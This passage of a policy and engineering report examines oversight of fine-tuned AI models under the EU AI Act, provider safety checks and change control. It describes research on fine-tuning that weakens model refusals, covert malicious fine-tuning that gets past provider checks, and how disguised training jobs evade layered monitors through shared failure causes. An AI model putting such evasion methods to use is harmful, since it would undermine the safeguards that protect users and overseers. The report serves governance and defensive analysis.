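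A legal provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Legal providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

The Act doesn't specify how large a modification must be before these duties pass to the customer. The Commission, the EU's executive, gave its answer in July 2025 in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A customer becomes the legal provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission uses computing effort, or compute, measured in floating-point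 operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A modification counts as significant if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the customer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

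Suppose the clinic tunes a model with 200 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original model and a one-third threshold of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the clinic's 300 examples average 1,000 tokens each and the service passes through them three times, the job covers 900,000 tokens and uses about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The clinic could run this job more than five million times before reaching the one-third threshold, or about three million times before reaching the fixed threshold for systemic-risk models.

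Fine-tuning through an API also raises the question of whether the clinic or the provider has modified the model. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment and says that control of the weights may be an important factor.

Who counts as the modifier affects the provider's duties more than the clinic's. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If the provider counts as the modifier, there is a good argument that its existing duties extend to the tuned version. If the clinic does, its fine-tuning job is far below the threshold, so the clinic doesn't become a legal provider, and it is less clear who must assess what the training changed.

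The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so most companies have good reason to follow them.

### Is compute the right test?

The case for the threshold is strongest for small firms. A customer can usually tell from the size of its job that it is far below the limit, without hiring a lawyer or testing the model. The European Commission argues in its *General FAQ* that the threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. If the clinic became a legal provider, it would have to write technical documentation for a model whose weights it has never seen. For a systemic-risk model, it would also have to run evaluations that only a specialist could do.

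A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike. Training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would catch some customers just because they chose a larger base model. For a modification, a legal provider only has to document the changes and the new training data. Compute is a fair guide to whether there is enough new data to justify a copyright policy and a public summary.

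Compute is a much worse guide to changes in behaviour. Qi and colleagues weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on Alpaca, which has only about 52,000 short examples. Even at 200 tokens each, a single pass covers about 10 million tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. The job would have had to be more than 60,000 times larger to reach one third of that. Llama-2-7B is slightly too small to meet the Commission's compute test for a general-purpose model, but in the experiments on larger models, small jobs changed behaviour too.

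The Commission's reasoning on systemic risk is also open to question. It places the extra duties on a customer above the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Research on emergent misalignment and on forecasting from training data gives little reason to believe that, at least for someone who has only read the training file.

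Weaker refusals don't necessarily mean a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could still find such a change after a small fine-tuning job, however, because its compute test is only indicative. The FAQ leaves less room for this, since it says modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test today and that it may revise its approach.

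Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a harmful job and a harmless one can use the same amount of compute. A low enough threshold would make thousands of clinics providers under the law without identifying which of their models are dangerous. It would make more sense to keep the high threshold for customers and expect the company that holds the weights to test each tuned model, since that company can compare it with the original.

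### High-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the products and tools that people build with models. It classes some uses as high-risk, including ranking emergency patients by urgency. Before selling a high-risk system, the seller must show through a process called conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping.

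A business can take on the original provider's obligations by putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or repurposing another system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

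Suppose a hospital buys a system that ranks emergency patients and fine-tunes its model on local records. If the vendor planned for this kind of tuning and covered its effects in the assessment, the hospital hasn't substantially modified the system. If the vendor didn't plan for it, and the tuning makes the system less accurate for children so that it no longer meets the requirements, the hospital becomes the legal provider and needs a new assessment. The amount of compute doesn't matter, so tuning on ten examples could be a substantial modification even if a much larger planned job was not.

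This test depends on what the change does to the system, so it matches the evidence on fine-tuning better than the compute threshold does. But it is harder to apply, because the hospital has to evaluate the tuned system before it knows whether the rule covers the change. A change of purpose can also matter, even without more training. If the clinic started using its letter-writing model to rank emergency patients, it could become the legal provider of a high-risk system.

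The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies what the original provider must then give the new one: technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the original provider's terms could therefore leave the new provider with all of its own duties but much less help in meeting them.

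Under a separate rule in the amended Act, the legal provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. This applies to general-purpose models, even free and open-source ones. The amendment allows fines for breaking either rule. For a fine-tuned model, the agreement could cover the exact version of the base model, the results of the provider's safety checks, and notice of retirement. A customer could ask for these terms now, before the law requires an agreement.

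### What applies in December 2026

The Commission can already enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but the rules on high-risk systems don't yet apply.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of legal providers of general-purpose models | In application since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Compliance due by 2 August 2027 |
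| One-third compute threshold | The Commission's current, non-binding interpretation |
| Substantial modification of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Substantial modification of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development at that point, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

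Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that started using a triage system in early 2027 could keep using it unchanged after December 2027, but fine-tuning it in 2028 might bring it under the full rules. The amendment doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a significant change, so the hospital would have to judge that from its records and tests of each version.

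## Whether provider checks amount to configuration control

A provider can claim that its checks amount to configuration control only if five statements are true of its fine-tuning service:

1. The provider identifies every change to an approved version of the model.
2. It assesses the effects of each change before approving it.
3. Someone with authority approves the change against stated criteria.
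4. The provider verifies the result.
5. It keeps a record that lets others reconstruct the change and reverse it.

Current fine-tuning services are good at identifying and reversing changes but poor at assessing their effects in advance. They approve and verify changes only in part, and a customer's record of a job omits much of what an outsider would need to reconstruct the job.

### Identifying the change

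OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists 19 fields in the record that the service creates when a customer starts a job. Besides the base model, file identifier, settings and seed mentioned earlier, they include the customer's organisation, the training method and the number of tokens processed. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the record also contains the grader, including its source code if the customer wrote it as a program.

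However, the record identifies the training data only by the ID of a file that OpenAI stores and the customer can delete. It gives a multiplier for the learning rate but not the rate itself, and a setting can appear as "auto" instead of a number. Someone who has only the record may therefore not know what data the model learned from or how large the adjustments were.

The provider could easily fix the problem with deleted files by recording a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character changes. If the clinic deleted its letters from the service to protect patients, the provider could later use the hash to confirm that the clinic's own copy matched the file used for fine-tuning. None of the 19 fields holds a hash, though OpenAI may keep one internally.

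What people can identify also depends on the information they have access to. An outside auditor has to rely on what the customer and the provider choose to share.

| Item | Customer | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Dated name | Name and weights | Dated name, from the customer |
| Training file | Full contents | Full contents until the customer deletes it | Whatever the customer shares |
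| Settings and seed | As listed in the record | Exact values | The customer's copy of the record |
| Checkpoints | Answers and training curves | Weights | Answers, if the customer gives access |
| Safety tests | Categories the model failed | Questions, thresholds and any scores it keeps | Whatever the provider discloses |

The table omits the reason for the change because OpenAI's record has no dedicated field for it. Customers can attach up to 16 notes of up to 512 characters each. A clinic could use these to record the job's purpose and who approved it, but OpenAI doesn't require either.

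### Assessing the effects in advance

The factory's engineer could work out what a new temperature limit would affect because only three modules read that number. A provider can't do the same with a training file. Its scan checks for harmful content but doesn't predict what the model will learn, and the best forecasting system described earlier was too inaccurate to justify rejecting jobs automatically.

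A defender of provider checks could reply that the provider can measure the effects of tuning instead of predicting them. A tuned model can't harm the public while it stays unused on the provider's machines, so the provider can test it before deciding whether to release it. The factory did much the same when it tried the new limit on a spare tank. If "approval" means approval to deploy, the provider does assess the change before approving it.

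This is a good answer about timing, but it leaves the provider with less evidence than the factory had. The factory had an impact analysis as well as its tests, and the hazard analysis revealed a risk to the tank's lining that all nine tests would have missed. A provider whose only assessment is its usual test suite has no separate way to identify which tests are missing.

The provider also can't use impact analysis to reduce testing. The engineer could skip 231 of the 240 tests because the change couldn't affect their results. Fine-tuning can affect any answer, so the provider can't safely assume that any of the base model's test results still hold.

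An auditing agent comes closest to a separate impact analysis, because it uses the training file to decide what to test. Agents still make too many mistakes to approve or reject jobs alone, but a provider could store their hypotheses about each model with the job record, so that a later reviewer could see which effects the agent had considered or overlooked.

### Who approves, and by what criteria

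The provider uses automatic thresholds to determine whether a customer may deploy a tuned model, and then someone at the customer's organisation decides whether to deploy it. An automatic threshold can count as approval by someone with authority if a responsible person chose it and decided which jobs it should cover. But OpenAI's job record doesn't name that person, the safety tests or the thresholds, so a reader who sees the status "succeeded" knows that the job finished but can't tell which version of the tests the model passed.

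A fine-tuning job that passes a provider's safety tests may fail them later, possibly because the tests have changed. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it, a task with no obvious connection to any category of harm. After a new tuned model failed OpenAI's tests, the developer repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, seed and settings, and this time the model failed. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, said that the company had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and that previously rejected jobs might need a day or two before a retry. It didn't explain the cause.

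One developer's account doesn't establish how often such reversals happen, and chance could explain a single reversal if the model was close to a threshold. But the reply suggests the problem was at OpenAI's end, either in the tests or in the training. The two job records would have listed the same base model, data, seed and settings, so no one could have told from them why one model passed and the other failed.

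A better-documented change is that OpenAI retired its older text-moderation models in October 2025, after six months' notice, and recommended a newer classifier. A developer who had checked a training file with an older model can no longer repeat that check.

Providers have good reason to change their tests, since fixed tests would miss newly discovered attacks. Configuration control allows for this by treating the tests as controlled items too. A provider could number each version of its test suite, record the number for every job and keep a set of tuned models with known results.

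Suppose the panel has 50 models, and 46 of them pass version 7 of the tests. If only 30 of those 46 pass version 8, the new version is stricter, and staff can examine the other 16 to see whether they should fail. A customer whose model fails version 8 could then find out whether it would have passed version 7. The provider could do all this without publishing its questions or thresholds.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

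A medical device manufacturer usually needs to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. However, it can describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan, as part of an application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

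FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts of a plan for devices that use AI, and the August 2025 edition keeps all three. Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious skin lesions:

- The description of modifications states what will change. The company plans to retrain the model on more images from the same type of camera.
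- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install it. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance, such as detecting at least 92% of dangerous lesions in images from hospitals that supplied no training data.
- The impact assessment weighs benefits against risks and explains how the tests address each risk. Retraining might improve overall accuracy but make the software worse for patients with darker skin, so the company would test that group separately.

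If the retrained model detects only 91%, the company can't install it under the plan.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and these must stay within the device's intended use. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The plan has its own version number, and the manufacturer will generally need the FDA's approval again to alter it. A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals if it specifies the local conditions that justify them. Making such local changes is similar to fine-tuning a model on a customer's own data.

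A provider could offer the clinic a similar plan.

| Part of the plan | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Starting point | One dated base model, never an already tuned model |
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning on up to 1,000 letters, with fixed settings and adapter size |
| Purpose | Turning doctors' notes into referral letters |
| Quality | Passes the clinic's checks on 300 new letters |
| Safety | Complies with at most 1 percentage point more harmful requests than the base model |
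| Use | Accepts only requests in the clinic's template |

The limits on training are easy to enforce, but they restrict the size of a job more than its effect, and small jobs weakened refusals in several of the experiments described earlier. The provider would therefore depend heavily on the safety criterion, and would need to test it on enough requests. If the base model complies with 5% of harmful requests, a test of 330 requests has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so it can't reliably detect a rise of one point. With 5,000 requests, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points.

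The comparison with medical devices works mainly because of the limit on use. A device has an intended use, so its manufacturer knows which inputs to test, whereas a general-purpose chat model can receive almost anything. If the clinic's model accepted only doctors' notes and a separate filter rejected any answer that wasn't a referral letter, weaker refusals on other subjects would matter much less. Customers who wanted a general assistant couldn't work within these limits, so their models would need a fuller review.

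The comparison is weaker when the customer is malicious. A device manufacturer must identify itself to the FDA, which can take legal action, including seizing devices, if the manufacturer departs from the plan. A fine-tuning provider would write the plan, approve it and judge the results itself. A customer using covert malicious fine-tuning could also stay within every limit on the training data, so an advance plan would do more to control accidental damage than deliberate misuse.

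### Verification with several checks

Providers use more than one check to verify that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's approach as "defense in depth", with separate protections during research, internal use and public release. If one protection misses a problem, another may catch it, but the extra protections help less if they tend to miss the same problems.

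Suppose a provider scans the training data, audits the tuned model and monitors its use, and each check misses 20% of harmful jobs. If the checks fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of harmful jobs get past all three. If every check misses the same jobs, 20% get through and two of the three checks add nothing. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail. In the factory, for example, two temperature sensors from the same faulty batch could both read too low.

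Even a small group of hard cases can make a large difference. Suppose 10% of harmful jobs are well disguised, and each check misses 90% of them. Each check must then miss about 12.2% of the other harmful jobs for its overall miss rate to stay at 20%. If the checks fail independently within each group, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.122³ ≈ 7.5%

This is about nine times the 0.8% that the provider would get by multiplying the overall miss rates. Almost all the missed jobs are well disguised. An adversary who could disguise every job this well would get past all three checks in 73% of attempts (0.9³).

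The safety checks in fine-tuning services share some causes of failure. Microsoft uses the same four categories of harm to scan training data, test tuned models, and filter requests and answers. Harm outside those categories could therefore pass all three checks and go undetected unless another safeguard caught it. In the 2024 test on GPT-4, covert training got past several kinds of check.

Providers can best respond to disguised training files by combining checks that rely on different information. A data scan examines the text, a probe measures the model's activations, and an identity check verifies who the customer is. A disguise that gets a file past the scan may not work against the other two.

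However, different checks may not fail independently. To measure how much their failures overlap, a provider could create 200 harmful jobs and count how many get past every check. It would have to run every check on each job, even after one had flagged it, to see which failures overlapped. In the example above, one or two of the 200 jobs would get past every check if the checks were independent, compared with about 15 if they had the shared weakness. Even if none did, the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.5%, and the result would cover only the kinds of harmful job the provider had thought to create.

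Adding checks also produces more false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 2% of harmless jobs, together they flag nearly 6%. Verification can therefore become stricter and more burdensome for customers without catching many more of the best-disguised jobs.

### Reconstructing and reversing a change

A provider can reverse a fine-tuning job more easily than the factory can reverse a changed limit, because the provider can remove the adapter or redirect requests to an earlier tuned model without visiting any equipment.

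Other models may still be affected if the clinic trained the faulty model further or used its letters to train another one. A chain of job records could identify models trained directly from the faulty one, but the records wouldn't show that an uploaded file contained the faulty model's letters unless the clinic declared it.

Reconstructing the job is harder because, as OpenAI and Microsoft both warn, the same seed and settings may give different results in rare cases. Rounding is one possible cause. A computer that keeps four significant figures calculates (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, because it rounds after each addition, but it calculates 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1,001. Real processors keep more digits, but processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

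For many purposes, the provider can keep the adapter instead of repeating the training. It can then restore the same tuned weights by combining the adapter with the original base model, so an investigator can examine the model that caused a problem rather than an imperfect copy. But the adapter works as intended only with that base model. Adding it to a newer model produces a combination that nobody has trained or tested, and if the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the adapter can't be added at all.

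When a provider retires a base model, the customer therefore loses both the baseline and the tuned model built on it. If the clinic uses a tuned version of GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's platform, it can't start another fine-tuning job there from 6 January 2027, and its existing model will stop working when OpenAI retires GPT-4.1. It will then have to retrain on another company's service or switch to prompting. Either way, it will need to test the letters again, because the old results came from a model it no longer uses.

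The clinic could also lose its test tools. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where developers could run their own tests, to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down on 30 November. The company published instructions for moving to Promptfoo, another testing tool. The clinic should keep its own copy of its test notes, the old model's letters and the marking criteria so that it can still compare a replacement with the old model after the old model is gone.

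Suppliers of engineering parts also discontinue them, so retiring a model doesn't by itself rule out configuration control. The factory would treat a replacement controller as a new change and assess it before installation. But the factory can often keep a spare controller, while a fine-tuning customer has no copy of the base weights. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

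The provider also has to repeat work, such as preparing its detectors for the replacement. It could keep the old weights for investigations after it stops serving them to customers. Without those weights, it might have complete job records but no way to run the models they describe.

### What OpenAI asks of its own training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for its most advanced reinforcement learning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any such training run. It wants these documents to become safety cases, which it defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk".

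OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines resemble configuration control in several ways. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the case, and OpenAI should keep tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do during training and testing. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time, training should pause automatically.

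OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour. This counts as approval for configuration control because OpenAI could refuse to let the training go ahead.

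A provider couldn't ask its chief scientist to review thousands of fine-tuning jobs that might cost $120 each. That would also be disproportionate, since a small job is unlikely to give a model major new abilities. But the provider could write one safety case for the whole service, explaining why it considers jobs acceptable if they stay within certain limits and pass certain tests. A colleague could look for weaknesses, and a senior person could approve it. Each job would then need only evidence that it met the conditions, as under an FDA change plan, and reviewers could concentrate on jobs that didn't.

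According to 卜, the guidelines also require a plan to pause all affected runs if OpenAI finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can remove the effects.

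A fine-tuning provider could apply the same rule to its checks. Suppose it discovers that version 7 of its data scan misses a particular disguise. That weakens the evidence that tuned models which passed version 7 are safe, including those approved months earlier. If each job record included the scan version, the provider could find those models, retest them and withdraw any that failed. Without the version number, it would have to retest every model still in use or leave some running despite knowing that the check they passed was faulty.
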